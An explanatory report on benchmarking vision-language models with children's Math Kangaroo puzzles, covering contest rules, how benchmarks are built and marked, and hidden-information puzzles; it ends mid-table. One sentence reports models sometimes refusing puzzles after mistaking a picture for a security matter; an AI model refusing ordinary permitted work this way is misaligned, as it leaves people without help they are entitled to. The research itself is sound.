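# Testing AI models on children's maths competition puzzles with diagrams: what the scores measure and what they miss

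## What are children's competition puzzles, and why give them to AI models?

Math Kangaroo is an international multiple-choice maths contest for schoolchildren. It takes place every March and consists of short puzzles about numbers, shapes, patterns and logic, many with a picture. Since about 2022, researchers have given these puzzles to AI models that accept images as well as text, to test how well the models handle diagrams and how they compare with children.

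### The contest

André Deledicq started the contest in France in 1991, modelling it on the Australian Mathematics Competition, which is probably why some accounts, such as Laird's *CMU Welcomes Young Problem Solvers for 2026 Math Kangaroo Competition* (2026), say it began in Australia in the 1980s. More than six million children now take part each year, according to the Australian Maths Trust's *Kangourou sans Frontières* page. The national organisers belong to an association, Kangourou sans Frontières ("Kangaroo without borders", AKSF), which reported 111 participating countries for 2025 in its June newsletter (AKSF, 2025). The United States accounts for a small part of the total, with 53,562 participants at 1,080 centres according to Math Kangaroo USA's *2025 Annual Highlights* (2026).

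The US contest has a separate paper for each of six grade groups, from grades 1–2 to grades 11–12. According to Math Kangaroo USA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the papers for grades 1–4 have 24 items (an item is one problem in a test) and the papers for older children have 30. Each item has five answer options, one of them correct. A third of the items are worth 3 points, a third 4 and a third 5, so the top score is 96 for the younger children and 120 for the older ones. Wrong answers lose no points, so a child who is stuck has good reason to guess. The time limit is 75 minutes.

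Member countries propose hundreds of puzzles each year. According to Math Kangaroo USA's *Engaging Problems and Enjoyable Solutions*, the selection committees keep 168, enough for two papers of 24 items and four of 30. The organisers intend the 3-point items to exercise basic skills and the 5-point items to require critical thinking and creativity. Each country then translates and adapts the problems and sorts them into its own grade groups (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Benchmarks*). Rules also vary by country. In Sweden, junior-level pupils get 60 minutes for 24 items and may use paper for sketching, but not a calculator or scissors.

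Two items from that Swedish paper, *Kängurutävlingen 2025* (Nationellt centrum för matematikutbildning, Sweden's national centre for mathematics education, 2025), which has an English version, differ completely in the role a picture plays. In the fourth item, proposed by Afghanistan, pupils are told that Kangaroo Day falls on the third Thursday in March and must find its earliest possible date. The options are 14, 15, 20, 21 and 22 March. The third Thursday is always 14 days after the first, which can be no earlier than 1 March, so the answer is 15 March. The wrong options are well chosen, because 20 March, the third Thursday in 2025, will tempt a child who remembers when the contest was, and 21 March is the latest possible date.

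This is a text-only item, because the words contain everything a solver needs. The first item in the same paper is about a brochure whose flaps have transparent windows. Pupils must add up the numbers that show through after folding both flaps over. The numbers and the windows appear only in the figure, so someone with only the wording would have to guess among the five options.

Many puzzles fall between these. In a 2025 puzzle for grades 3 and 4, Rene gives six sheep 210 grams of food, and the smallest sheep gets twice as much as each of the others. A picture of the sheep helps a child mark off seven equal portions of 30 grams and see that the smallest gets 60 grams, but the words alone are enough to solve the puzzle. The usual label for any problem with a picture is "image-text item", whether or not the picture is needed, so it covers both the sheep puzzle and the brochure puzzle.

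Most competition puzzles for young children include a picture. In *Evaluating Large Vision-and-Language Models on Children's Mathematical Olympiads*, Cherian, Peng and colleagues (2024) collected all 840 items from the US competition papers of 2020 to 2024, and about 69% of them had a picture. The share was 89% in grades 1–2 and 49% in grades 11–12, so pictures become less common as the mathematics gets harder.

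### How a model takes the test

A vision-language model is an AI model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o or Google's Gemini models, that takes images and text as input and answers in text. In the usual design, a visual encoder cuts the picture into small patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers that captures something of its content, perhaps an edge, a colour or part of a digit. Software also splits the question into short pieces of text, called tokens, and converts each token into a list of numbers. Both sets of lists enter a language model, the kind of system behind a text-only chatbot, as one long sequence. The language model calculates which token is likely to come next, adds one to the end of the sequence and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. *Evaluating Visual Mathematics in Multimodal LLMs* (Igualde-Sáez, Rhomrasi and colleagues, 2025) counts Flamingo among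 the pioneering systems that combined a visual encoder with a text-only language model. Flamingo used a different design, which passed the visual information in through extra layers inside the language model instead of placing it in the sequence.

The procedure doesn't guarantee that the picture contributes to the answer. If the encoder loses the position of a window in the brochure, the language model will still produce a fluent paragraph ending in an answer letter.

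Studies run this exchange differently. Dekoninck and colleagues gave each model a single image containing both the wording and the diagram, and asked for a letter from A to E. Cherian and colleagues supplied the wording as text and the diagram as an image, and told the model to explain its intermediate steps before choosing. A program then has to find the choice in the reply. In *M3Kang*, by Torres-Camps, Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026), the program took the last answer letter in the reply and recorded "no answer" if it found none. This kind of marking checks only the letter, so a reply with sound working but a slip in the final line scores nothing, and a muddled reply that happens to end in the right letter gets full marks.

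A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers and a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models on the same problems. The usual score for the Kangaroo benchmarks is accuracy, the share of items answered correctly. Unlike the contest's own score, accuracy ignores how many points each item is worth. A child in grade 2 who solves all the 3-point and 4-point items but none of the 5-point ones gets 16 of 24 items right, an accuracy of 67%, but only 56 of the 96 points, or 58%. Cherian and colleagues calculated a comparable figure for a whole group of children by averaging the share of correct responses on each item over the contest paper.

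Accuracy on a multiple-choice test should be compared with the chance level, the accuracy expected from random guessing, which is 20% when each question has five options. According to the summary of a 2025 study in Math Kangaroo USA's *Research & Case Studies*, Marko Stanković and colleagues submitted 84 tasks from the 2024 contest, as images, to a tool named AI Math Solver. It got 24 right, or just under 30%. Random guessing would have got about 17 right, so the score is weaker evidence of ability than it may seem.

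Models can score below the 20% expected from guessing, though. In January 2026, Torres-Camps and colleagues reported that Gemma-12B, a small Google model, reached only 18.8% on the English version of the M3Kang benchmark. They attributed this to its failure to give answers in the required format. Children filling in an answer sheet rarely have this problem. In a model, an accuracy below 20% is more likely to reflect formatting failures than a tendency to choose wrong answers.

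### Why researchers chose these puzzles

AI researchers could use harder mathematics, including olympiad problems and questions from new research papers. The children's contest appeals to them partly because a solver needs to know so little. Piotr Hajlasz, who ran the contest at the University of Pittsburgh from 2007 to 2020, told Laird that the problems need no special skills beyond school mathematics, yet are nothing like ordinary class exercises. The selection committees require a puzzle to fit the curriculum for its grade group without being a textbook problem.

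In a 4-point question for grades 1 and 2 from 2025, twelve pieces of fruit lie on a table. Vera takes away 2 pears, 4 apples and half of the oranges, leaving only oranges, and the child must work out how many remain. Apart from the pears and apples there were 6 pieces, all of them oranges, so 3 remain. When a model fails a university calculus question, it may lack the relevant theorem or be unable to use it, and a researcher can't tell which from the failure alone. A missing theorem is very unlikely to explain a failure on the fruit question. Igualde-Sáez and colleagues make a similar point when they recommend the contest for its emphasis on logic over routine calculation.

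The argument is weaker for older children's papers. In one problem from the Swedish junior paper, the base of a triangle grows by 50% while its height shrinks by a third, and pupils must compare the old and new areas, which are equal because 1.5 × 2/3 = 1. This problem needs only the formula for a triangle's area, but others on the paper involve prime numbers and the geometry of circles.

The puzzles are also easy to mark. Each question has one right letter and four wrong ones, so a program can mark thousands of replies without judgement calls and apply the same standard to children's answer sheets. Proofs are much harder to mark. Dekoninck and colleagues note that proofs often need expert human judges, but also acknowledge that questions with short final answers can allow shortcuts and guesses.

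The papers are also graded by age. Cherian and colleagues assumed that someone who can do the grade 12 paper can normally do the grade 1 paper too, because the later skills build on the earlier ones. They therefore expected a model that reasons as people do to score higher on the papers for younger children and, within each paper, on the items that children find easier. A benchmark with a single level of difficulty could not test the first expectation. It is less clear how much a departure from this pattern would prove, because a model might reason well and still have difficulty with different items than children do, especially when the easiest papers contain the most pictures.

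The contest also provides unusually good records of human performance, collected from children who sat the real paper under contest conditions. Many earlier benchmarks either compared models only with other models or relied on a small number of human volunteers. Joanna Matthiesen, the chief executive of Math Kangaroo USA, is a co-author of the Cherian study, and her organisation provided results for nearly 30,000 children a year, including the options they chose and the time they took. Torres-Camps and colleagues had data from more than 68,000 students.

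Some researchers use the puzzles mainly for their pictures. Dekoninck and colleagues run MathArena, a platform that tests AI models on mathematics and now concentrates on research-level problems. They added the 2025 Kangaroo papers because they regarded visual reasoning as a major bottleneck for models. The contest mixes text-only and image-text items at every level, so researchers can compare a model's results on the two kinds within a single contest paper.

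Igualde-Sáez and colleagues add that the organisers keep the problems secret until the contest, so that a model cannot recite an answer from its training data. This protection is temporary. The Swedish organisers told teachers not to circulate the 2025 problems outside the classroom until after 30 April. After that, anyone could post them online, where developers collect text and images to train new models.

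### Two claims to test

People tend to conclude from the scores either that the model reasons or that it is worse than a seven-year-old. Both conclusions have a source in Cherian and colleagues' 2024 paper. They credited the models of the day with "increasingly powerful reasoning skills" on problems for higher grades, but wrote that the same models "lack the foundations to correctly answer problems designed for younger children".

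To say that a model reasons is to say that it worked from the facts in the puzzle to the answer through steps that depend on one another. Accuracy is only the number of correct answers, however the model reached them. A model that correctly answers 15 March to the Kangaroo Day puzzle may have counted forward from the earliest possible first Thursday. But a random guess would also be right one time in five, and a model whose training data included the Swedish paper and its answer key could have recalled the answer. On an image-text item, the model may also have got the answer from the wording alone. A high score supports the claim that a model reasons only so far as someone has ruled out these other explanations.

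The comparison with a seven-year-old rests on figures from one paper. On the grade 1–2 items, Cherian and colleagues measured an accuracy of 41.6% for GPT-4o, against 58.8% for first-graders and 67.6% for second-graders. The gap is real, but it doesn't support a claim about seven-year-olds in general, because the children in the records had entered a maths contest, for which US families pay a fee, and may well be better at such puzzles than most children of their age. The models also keep changing. By 2026 Dekoninck and colleagues had retired their Kangaroo benchmark along with their other competition tests, citing contamination (test problems or answers in the training data) and saturation (scores so close to the maximum that they no longer distinguish the leading models).

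## How is a contest paper turned into a benchmark?

Contest papers are printed for children to answer in pencil. To test a vision-language model on them, researchers have to choose the papers, extract the text and figures, often translate the text, remove duplicate and damaged questions, and decide how to ask each question and mark each answer. Any of these decisions can change a model's score, even if the model stays the same.

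Six benchmarks use contest problems in different ways. Cherian and colleagues built the oldest, SMART-101, from 101 puzzles for grades 1 and 2, adding about 2,000 computer-generated versions of each. *Measuring Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning with the MATH-Vision Dataset* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents MATH-Vision, a set of 3,040 competition problems in 16 subjects and 5 levels of difficulty. Cherian and colleagues collected US items for SMART-840, and in 2025 Igualde-Sáez and colleagues compiled a set in four languages. Torres-Camps and colleagues built M3Kang from Catalan papers, and Dekoninck and colleagues built MathArena's Kangaroo 2025 from an Albanian one.

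| Benchmark | Source and years of the papers | Size | Languages | What the model receives | Children's results per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART-101 | Kangaroo, grades 1–2 | 101 puzzles, about 2,000 versions of each | English | Text and picture separately | None |
| MATH-Vision | 19 contests, about half the items from Kangaroo | 3,040 items | English | Text and pictures separately | None (100 adults instead) |
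| SMART-840 | US, 2020–2024 | 840 items | English | Text and cropped figure separately | Nearly 30,000 children a year |
| Four-language set | Australia, France, Spain and Valencia, 2014–2024 | Papers for 5 or 6 age levels per country | English, French, Spanish, Catalan | Text and figures separately | None |
| M3Kang | Catalonia, 2007–2024 | 1,747 items before translation | 108 | Image of the whole item, plus its text | Over 68,000 pupils, 2024 only |
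| MathArena Kangaroo 2025 | Albania, 2025 | 168 items | English, translated | One screenshot | None |

### Choosing the papers

Researchers made most of their choices of contest papers for practical reasons. Cherian and colleagues began with 2020 because they could not get children's results for earlier years. Dekoninck and colleagues took the Albanian paper because its pictures were better quality than those in other versions. Torres-Camps and colleagues had permission from the Catalan Mathematical Society to use its papers. Wang and colleagues used only questions that organisers such as the Austrian Kangaroo association publish free on their websites.

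The choice of country matters because each country selects and sorts the puzzles differently. In the four-language set, the English papers come from Australia and start with children aged 6 to 8. The French papers start at age 10, and the Spanish and Catalan ones at 12. GPT-4o scored 30.5% on the English items with images and 40.6% on the Spanish ones. This is poor evidence that it handles diagrams better in Spanish, because the questions differ and the English papers include some for much younger children. Torres-Camps and colleagues call such comparisons unfair, so they translated a single pool of puzzles into every language.

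Using contest papers going back to 2007 gives a benchmark more items and therefore steadier scores, but older puzzles are more likely to have appeared in a model's training data. MathArena avoids much of that risk by using a single recent year, but it has only about 30 items per grade group, so one item changes a group's accuracy by more than 3 percentage points.

MATH-Vision is a special case because much of it does not come from Kangaroo. The contest supplied 1,499 of the 3,040 problems, or 49%. Another 759 come from US competitions for middle and high schools, and 535 from British competitions. Some of the British problems are from the Grey and Pink Kangaroo, which are British versions of the same contest, so the actual Kangaroo share is somewhat above 49%. Even so, a MATH-Vision score is at best a rough guide to how a model would do on a Kangaroo paper.

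### Taking every item or filtering

Cherian and colleagues used every question in the US papers so that their own selection could not bias the result. Wang and colleagues instead considered only problems with pictures, from competitions that use pictures often, which gave them about 9,000 candidates. Ten annotators, all senior science students, then discarded questions with missing text, wrong images, or private or offensive content. That left 3,352 questions, or 3,040 after duplicates were removed.

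Restricting a benchmark to picture problems has a large effect on the total score. A model that solves 80% of text-only items and 50% of image-text items on any paper would score 59% on SMART-840, where about 69% of the items have pictures. The same model would score 64% on M3Kang, where 932 of the 1,747 items have a figure, and 50% on a collection made up entirely of picture problems.

Because pictures are more common in the papers for younger children, this imaginary model would score 53% on SMART-840's grade 1–2 items and 65% on its grade 11–12 items. It would appear to be better at harder mathematics, even though its accuracy on each kind of item is the same in every grade. Researchers can remove this effect by reporting scores separately for items with and without pictures.

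Other filters are harder to notice. Wang and colleagues used commercial software to extract text and images from the source files, and much of what their annotators discarded had been extracted incompletely or incorrectly. Problems with several small pictures, or with pictures as answer options, are probably the most likely to be extracted badly, and they may also be among the hardest for a model to read correctly. If so, the remaining set is easier than the contests it came from. In *MathVerse* (2024), a benchmark of 2,612 geometry and function problems, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues deliberately left out problems with more than one diagram because the models of the time could not handle them. This is a reasonable way to get informative scores in a given year, but it makes the benchmark's content depend on the weaknesses of the models it tests.

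M3Kang also lost many items. The 2024 Catalan contest had eight levels with 24 or 30 items each, at least 192 in total, but the comparison with pupils covers 114. A filtered set can still rank models fairly, since they all face the same items, but it is less suitable for comparing models with children, whose contest scores cover the whole paper. Torres-Camps and colleagues had pupils' results for individual problems, so they could recalculate the pupils' scores on the remaining items.

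SMART-101 departs furthest from the original papers because it uses programs to produce new versions of a puzzle. Applied to the fruit question from the grade 1–2 paper, this method would change the numbers but keep the solution steps the same. In a new version, there might be 17 pieces of fruit, of which Vera takes 3 pears, 6 apples and half of the oranges, leaving 4 oranges. The program would have to keep the number of oranges even, or the answer would include half an orange.

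Cherian and colleagues point out that a few hundred contest items are too few to train a model, but that this many versions are enough. The versions also let researchers check whether a model that solves one version of a puzzle can solve the others. But the set's roughly 200,000 questions are variations on only 101 ideas, so a model that cannot handle one kind of puzzle may fail 2,000 questions. For judging how broadly a model can reason, the sample size is therefore closer to 101 than to 200,000.

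### Extracting the text and the figures

Contest papers usually come as PDF files, sometimes with each page stored as an image. Cherian and colleagues ran text-recognition software over the US papers, cropped the figures by hand and inspected every item for errors. Wang and colleagues had annotators check that each question still matched its picture, because the software sometimes returned text and images in the wrong order. Torres-Camps and colleagues drew a box around each question by hand.

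This work is tedious, but mistakes in it change the questions. If the software reads 2³ as 23, a model that reasons perfectly will get the wrong answer. If a crop cuts off the label on one side of a triangle, the model lacks information the child had. Mistakes can also help the model, such as leaving in an answer printed beside the question, so Torres-Camps and colleagues had their checking program flag any item that included its answer.

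Many items contain more than one picture. MATH-Vision, for example, has 3,472 images for its 3,040 problems. When the pictures are cut out of the page, someone has to record which answer option each one belongs to, which a child can see at a glance on the original page.

### Separate text or a single image

Four of the six benchmarks supply the text and figure separately, while MathArena supplies both in one screenshot. The Swedish puzzle about the brochure with windows in its flaps illustrates the difference.

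With separate inputs, the model gets the question and the five options as text, along with a picture that contains only the brochure. It has to find the numbers and windows, work out where the windows land, and add up the numbers. With a screenshot, it must first read the question, find the options, match each letter to its number, and keep those numbers apart from the ones in the brochure. The brochure also takes up less of the image, so it gets fewer of the visual encoder's patches and fine details are easier to lose. Dekoninck and colleagues used high-resolution screenshots, which reduces this risk.

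Each question is presented as a single image to make visual understanding as necessary as possible. This is also closer to what a child sees. But the score then combines two different skills, reading print and reasoning about a diagram. A model that misreads a 6 as an 8 in the question loses the same mark as one that folds the flap the wrong way. If a model gets 95% of the screenshots right, misreading can account for at most 5 percentage points of lost score, but for a model at 40% it could account for a large share of the errors.

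Torres-Camps and colleagues gave their models both an image of the whole item and its text, so that the results would reflect reasoning more than the ability to read print. A model that reads print poorly can rely on the typed text, but it still has to find the figure in an image that also contains the printed wording.

The input format also changes what a text-only item tests. SMART-840 would present the Kangaroo Day puzzle as plain text, without using the model's visual encoder, while MathArena would present it as an image of the text. In SMART-840, the score gap between text-only and image-text items therefore includes any difficulty the model has with images in general. Both kinds of item are images in MathArena, so the gap there depends more on the diagrams themselves.

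Supplying the text and figure separately also lets a researcher test whether a model needs the figure, by leaving it out and asking the question again. In a screenshot, the wording is part of the image, so someone has to type it out or blank out the figure first.

Measuring how much the input form matters requires the same problems in several forms. Comparing a SMART-840 score with a MathArena score is not enough, because the years, the countries and usually the models differ as well. *MathSight* (2025) provides such a test for university-level problems, presenting each figure in its original version, as a hand drawing and as a photograph. According to MathLLMs' dataset card for *Measuring Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning with the MATH-Vision Dataset*, a variant called MATH-Vision-Wild shows a subset of the MATH-Vision problems on printed paper, iPads, laptops and projectors, photographed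 from varying angles and in varying light. A model that does worse on the photographs has trouble reading the images, since the mathematics is identical.

### Translation

Dekoninck and colleagues translated the Albanian items into English before taking their screenshots. This may have made memorisation less of an advantage, because a model that had memorised an official English paper would not be given exactly the same wording. But a translator can make a puzzle easier, harder or ambiguous without noticing, because contest wording is short and the solution may depend on a phrase like "at least" or "each of the others".

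This problem arose on a much larger scale in M3Kang. For the English version, people compared every item with the Catalan original and graded the translation from 1 (unusable) to 4 (perfect). A second reviewer checked everything graded 1 or 2, and the team removed 42 mistranslated items, which would have made up about 2% of the set. The team had already excluded problems with specifically Catalan terms in the picture or the answers, because translation software does not redraw the figure.

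For the other languages, Torres-Camps and colleagues used back-translation. A program translates an item into, say, Basque. Several programs then translate the Basque back, and the chrF++ formula scores each result from 0 to 1 by counting the words and short runs of letters it shares with the original. The item stays in the Basque set if its best score is at least 0.625. To set this cut-off, the researchers counted a translation as good if it scored 0.5 against a human one, a threshold they admit is arbitrary. They found that scores against a human translation were about 0.8 times the back-translation scores, so they divided 0.5 by 0.8 to get 0.625.

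They also asked people to rate 140 translations in four languages. The ratings agreed fairly well with the automatic scores, with correlations from 0.73 for Korean to 0.87 for Spanish (1 would be perfect agreement), and few bad translations received high scores. Some errors will still get through, because the method detects only mistakes that remain visible when the text is translated back. One example in their paper is a puzzle about a path drawn on a box, described in the Catalan version as a rectangular prism. The Vietnamese version uses *lăng kính*, the word for a glass prism in optics, instead of the geometric term *lăng trụ*. Both words translate back as "prism", so the check misses the error. A model can probably still work out the intended meaning, since the figure shows the unfolded box.

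The cut-off also leaves the languages with very different numbers of items. French keeps 1,702 of the 1,747, Basque 574 and Tok Pisin, a language of Papua New Guinea, 110. The total is around 110,000 (the paper gives 111,198 in its text and 108,677 in its list of languages). If short, simple questions are kept more often, a language with few items will have an easier test. To check for this, Torres-Camps and colleagues took each of the 16 languages they tested and compared models' accuracy on the English versions of the items it kept with their accuracy on the whole English set. For Lingala, Tsonga, Estonian and Lithuanian, the most capable models showed a real difference, so the team left these four out of the comparison between languages.

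### Duplicates, damage and labels

The same puzzle can appear in the papers for two neighbouring age groups, and a benchmark that keeps both copies counts it twice. Wang and colleagues used software to find questions with similar wording and had people review the suspected duplicates. Torres-Camps and colleagues also searched for similar text, and kept only the copy from the lowest level. A shared puzzle is likely to be one of the easier ones for the older group, so removing it from that group's items makes the higher level harder than the paper those pupils sat.

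Items in M3Kang are particularly at risk of damage because the team put the cleaned or translated text back into each image, where it could cover part of the figure. They gave each item's image and text to a model and asked it to flag garbled text, hidden visual information or a mismatch between image and text. People corrected the flagged items, and for the English version the team repeated the process until the only remaining flags were false alarms. This catches many errors, but the checker is also an AI model that reads images, so it may miss a covered corner of a diagram for the same reason that the tested models misread diagrams.

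A few damaged items hardly matter when models score 40%, but they matter much more when scores approach 100%. A model with 95% accuracy on a set of 168 items gets about eight wrong. If three of those eight items are faulty, more than a third of the model's apparent failures may be due to errors in the benchmark.

Researchers also have to label the items. SMART-840 uses the organisers' grade groups and four topics, so its labels have the same meaning as in the contest. Wang and colleagues also began with the grades, making grades 1 and 2 level 1 and grades 3 to 6 level 2, then moved individual problems by hand when the level seemed wrong. Their levels may reflect difficulty better than the grades do, but level 1 no longer corresponds to any paper that children sat. In M3Kang, an AI model assigned the topics, and the team compared 48 of its decisions with human ones. A model given another prompt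 decided whether each item contained a figure, and the split between 932 figure items and 815 text-only items is based on those decisions.

### The prompt and the marking rule

The last step is to decide what to tell the model and what counts as a right answer. Cherian and colleagues wrote one prompt, found that it worked well for the commercial models, and used it in all their tests of those models. Igualde-Sáez and colleagues wrote their prompts in the language of each item and always asked for an explanation before the answer. Wang and colleagues used each model's recommended prompt where there was one, so they told some models to answer in "a single word or phrase" but asked GPT-4V to solve the problem and put the answer in a marked place. Using each model's usual prompt gives it a fair chance to show what it can do, but two models' scores may then differ partly because only one had room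 to work through the problem.

Marking rules differ most in how they treat a reply without a clear answer. Cherian and colleagues generally counted such replies as wrong, along with refusals, which sometimes happened because a model mistook a puzzle picture for a security matter. When Dekoninck and colleagues' program could not read an answer, it asked the model to state it again in the right format. A second AI model also judged each answer, and people reviewed the cases where it disagreed with the program, fewer than 1% of the total. Under the strict rule, the score partly measures whether a model follows instructions. Under the more forgiving rule, it comes closer to measuring mathematics alone, but models get a second chance to format their answers, which children in the contest do not.

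MATH-Vision also changes the task by presenting about half of its problems as free-form questions, with no answer options. Kangaroo papers and most of the US papers in the set are multiple-choice, so the builders must have removed the options from some problems. One easy problem asks how many bricks are missing from a wall. Without options, a guess is almost useless, and a model that counts nine can't check whether nine is listed and recount if it isn't. Random guessing scores 5.86% on the whole set, according to Wang and colleagues, and 20% on a Kangaroo paper, so the same score is further above chance on MATH-Vision.

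## How are puzzles with partly hidden information built, and what do they test?

In some contest puzzles, part of what the solver needs is covered, folded away or out of view. These hidden-information puzzles interest AI researchers because the solver has to read the picture correctly and also infer something it doesn't show. The kind of inference varies widely between puzzles.

### What the puzzles hide

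Missing digits are the simplest case. In one item of the 2025 Swedish junior paper from Nationellt centrum för matematikutbildning, pupils see the number 80□□, which is divisible by both 8 and 9, and must find the product of the missing digits. Since 8,000 is a multiple of 8, the last two digits must also form a multiple of 8. For the number to be divisible by 9, its four digits must add up to a multiple of 9. Only 64 meets both conditions, so the product is 24. A model can do this arithmetic without a picture.

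Another item on that paper hides the colours of numbered medals. An athlete has two gold and five silver medals, numbered 1 to 7. Six black-and-white photos show them three at a time (1, 2, 3, then 2, 3, 4, and so on round to 6, 7, 1), and each photo contains exactly one gold medal. The photos of 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6 have no medals in common, so they must show both golds between them, and 7 is silver. The same argument with other pairs of photos shows that 1 and 2 are silver. The gold in the first photo is therefore 3, the gold in the last is 6, and the answer is 3 + 6 = 9. Solvers can work out the colours by logic alone, and a typed list of the six trios would work as well as the photos.

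In some puzzles, the solver has to continue a pattern to find the part that is hidden. In an item from Matematikksenteret's *Kenguru DUO 2025* (2025), the answer key to a Norwegian contest paper, a star and a sun cover two numbers in a spiral. The child has to find the rule, work out that the star covers 10 and the sun covers 15, and add them to get 25.

Drawings of solid objects hide whatever faces away from the viewer. In one item on Benjamin, another Swedish paper from 2025, the child has to work out how many grey squares are needed to cover a cube. According to the answer key from Nationellt centrum för matematikutbildning, each face has one whole square and four halves, which makes three squares, so the six faces need 18. A drawing of a cube can show only three faces, so the child has to assume that the other three match.

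Puzzles with stacks of cubes also require an assumption about gravity. *Loop to Look Better* (2026), a paper on training vision-language models, reproduces a typical item in which no cube floats and the solver must find the smallest possible number of cubes in the stack. A visible cube on the third level must therefore have two cubes below it, even if neither can be seen. The item needs the words "at least" because more cubes could be hidden behind a tall column. The model in the paper correctly answered 13, counting 7 cubes in the bottom layer and 6 above it. The model didn't state which of the 13 were hidden, so its reply doesn't show whether it inferred any.

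When two shapes overlap, the solver may have to work out how far one extends across the other. An item in Mawhiba's *كانجارو موهبة للرياضيات 2025* (2025), the Saudi version of the contest, shows two rectangles inside a square, with an overlap of 18 cm². The lengths given are 5, 7, 7 and 8 cm. If the rectangles fill opposite corners, and their sides add up to 15 cm in one direction and 12 cm in the other, then the overlap measures 15 − s by 12 − s, where s is the side of the square. Its area is 18 cm² when s is 9, so the square's perimeter would be 36 cm, which is one of the options.

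Folding hides part of a sheet under another part. In another item from the Swedish junior paper, Alex folds a square along its diagonal, then folds a short side of the triangle onto the long side. The second fold halves a 45° angle, so the new triangle has angles of 45° and 22.5°, which leaves 112.5° for the third. Pupils need to know only that a crease divides an angle equally, whereas the brochure puzzle also requires them to keep track of positions.

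### Solving the brochure puzzle

The brochure has a panel of nine numbers between two flaps with windows cut in them. Pupils add up the numbers that still show through the windows when both flaps are folded over. Mawhiba used the same item, and its figure has 4, 9, 2 in the top row, 3, 5, 7 in the middle row and 8, 1, 6 in the bottom row.

In the official solution from Nationellt centrum för matematikutbildning, the left flap covers the left column and the bottom row. That leaves 9, 2, 5 and 7. The right flap then covers the right column, which removes the 2 and the 7. The sum is 9 + 5 = 14, option D.

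The numbers form a magic square, in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. A child who forgets that the left flap also covers the bottom row will add up the whole middle column, 9 + 5 + 1, and choose 15 (option E).

This puzzle probably doesn't test whether the solver knows that a flap turns over as it folds, swapping its left and right sides. Suppose a child imagines the flaps sliding across the panel without turning over. If both flaps are as wide as the panel, the left flap's solid column lands on the right column of numbers, and the right flap's lands on the left column. Both outer columns are still covered, and the middle of each flap stays in the middle either way, so the child still gets 14. A model's correct answer is therefore no evidence that it reversed the flaps, even if it worked entirely from the picture.

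A similar puzzle in the US paper for grades 5 and 6 gives the solver more help. In Math Kangaroo's *Grades 5-6 Video Solutions 2025* (2025), Mike folds the right flap of a flyer and sees 2, 3, 5 and 6 through its holes. He then folds the left flap, which covers the 2 and the 6, so the answer is 3 + 5 = 8. Because the question gives the result of the first fold, children can check that they understand how a flap lands before they work out the second fold.

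### The picture book with holes in its cover

In July 2024, Lennart Finke published *Picturebooks*, a small test based on a Kangaroo problem for grades 3 and 4. Each picture shows an open book, with holes in the cover on the left and drawings of objects on the first page on the right. The model gets a list of the objects and must name those that will be visible through the holes when the book is closed. Finke wrote a program that generates new books, so a model cannot have memorised the answers.

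The solution depends on distance from the spine, which doesn't change when the cover closes. Suppose the cover and the page each have n columns, numbered from left to right. Column 1 of the open cover is the furthest from the spine, so it lands on the page's furthest column, column n. In general, column c of the cover is n + 1 − c columns from the spine, counting the nearest as 1. The page's columns are numbered outwards from the spine, so a hole in column c of the cover lands on column n + 1 − c of the page. The hole's row stays the same because the spine is vertical.

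The table below represents an open book with three columns on each side.

| Cover, column 1 | Cover, column 2 | Cover, column 3 | Page, column 1 | Page, column 2 | Page, column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hole | | | kiwi | lemon | pear |
| | hole | | melon | ginger | avocado |

The hole in the top row is in column 1, so it lands on column 3 + 1 − 1 = 3 and reveals the pear. The hole in the bottom row is in column 2, so it lands on column 2 and reveals the ginger. Someone who forgot the reversal would name the kiwi and the ginger. They would get the ginger right only because the middle column stays in place, as in the brochure.

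Finke tested GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 generated books, with and without chain of thought (having the model write out its reasoning before it answers). The results follow, with each exact score also shown as a number of books.

| Model | Exactly right | Jaccard score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with written reasoning | 12% (6 of 50) | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o without | 8% (4 of 50) | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o-mini with written reasoning | 4% (2 of 50) | 0.43 |
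| GPT-4o-mini without | 2% (1 of 50) | 0.44 |
| Random guessing | 4% (2 of 50) | 0.20 |

The Jaccard score gives partial credit by dividing the number of objects that appear in both the model's answer and the correct answer by the number that appear in either. In the example Finke published, the listed objects were an avocado, ginger, a kiwi and a watermelon, and the correct answer was watermelon and ginger. GPT-4o's answer was avocado, watermelon and ginger. Two objects are in both answers and three are in at least one, so the Jaccard score is 2/3, or 0.67, while the exact score is 0.

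Fifty books are too few for a precise result. With 6 right out of 50, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 24%. The lower end is just above the 4% for random guessing, and the 4% is itself uncertain. Four objects allow 16 possible answers, so tossing a coin for each object would give the exact answer about 6% of the time. GPT-4o may have had slight ability at this task in 2024, but the exact scores are weak evidence of it.

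All four Jaccard scores are about twice the score for guessing or more. That looks more encouraging, but a model could get a fairly high Jaccard score by naming every object on the list. Its score on each book would then be the share of listed objects that are visible. In the published example, that strategy would score 2/4, or 0.50, which is higher than any of the models' averages. Over all 50 books, it would match GPT-4o's best result if an average of 45% of the objects were visible.

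Finke did not report that share, and it may have been lower, judging by the score for guessing. Choosing objects by coin toss would score about 0.35 on average for books where two of four objects are visible and 0.23 where only one is, but the reported figure is 0.20. If only a quarter of the objects were typically visible, naming everything would score 0.25 and could not explain the models' results. Still, a model that names too many objects would be expected to produce results like GPT-4o-mini's, with a Jaccard score of 0.44 but only one exact answer in 50. A future test could settle this by reporting the score for naming everything alongside the score for guessing.

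The published results cover only these two models from 2024. Nobody appears to have published a rerun on current models, although the code is free to use and a short trial takes a single command. The scores therefore don't show what models can do now.

### Finding out which step failed

A wrong answer to the picture-book puzzle can come from at least three mistakes. The model may put the holes in the wrong places, fail to reverse them, or find the right places on the page but match them to the wrong objects. In the published example, GPT-4o described a single hole that stretched across a block of squares, then looked for objects in "the corresponding positions on the right side". The first statement suggests that it had trouble locating the holes, and the second suggests that it didn't reverse them. But a model's explanation is not a reliable record of how it reached its answer, and one example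 can't show which mistake was most common.

Even a moderate error rate on individual objects makes completely correct answers much less common. If a model judged each of four objects correctly 80% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all four right on 41% of books. By the same calculation, an exact score of 12% would correspond to about 59% accuracy per object, compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

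Since a program draws the books, the same program could produce versions that isolate each step.

| Version of the puzzle | What the model still has to do |
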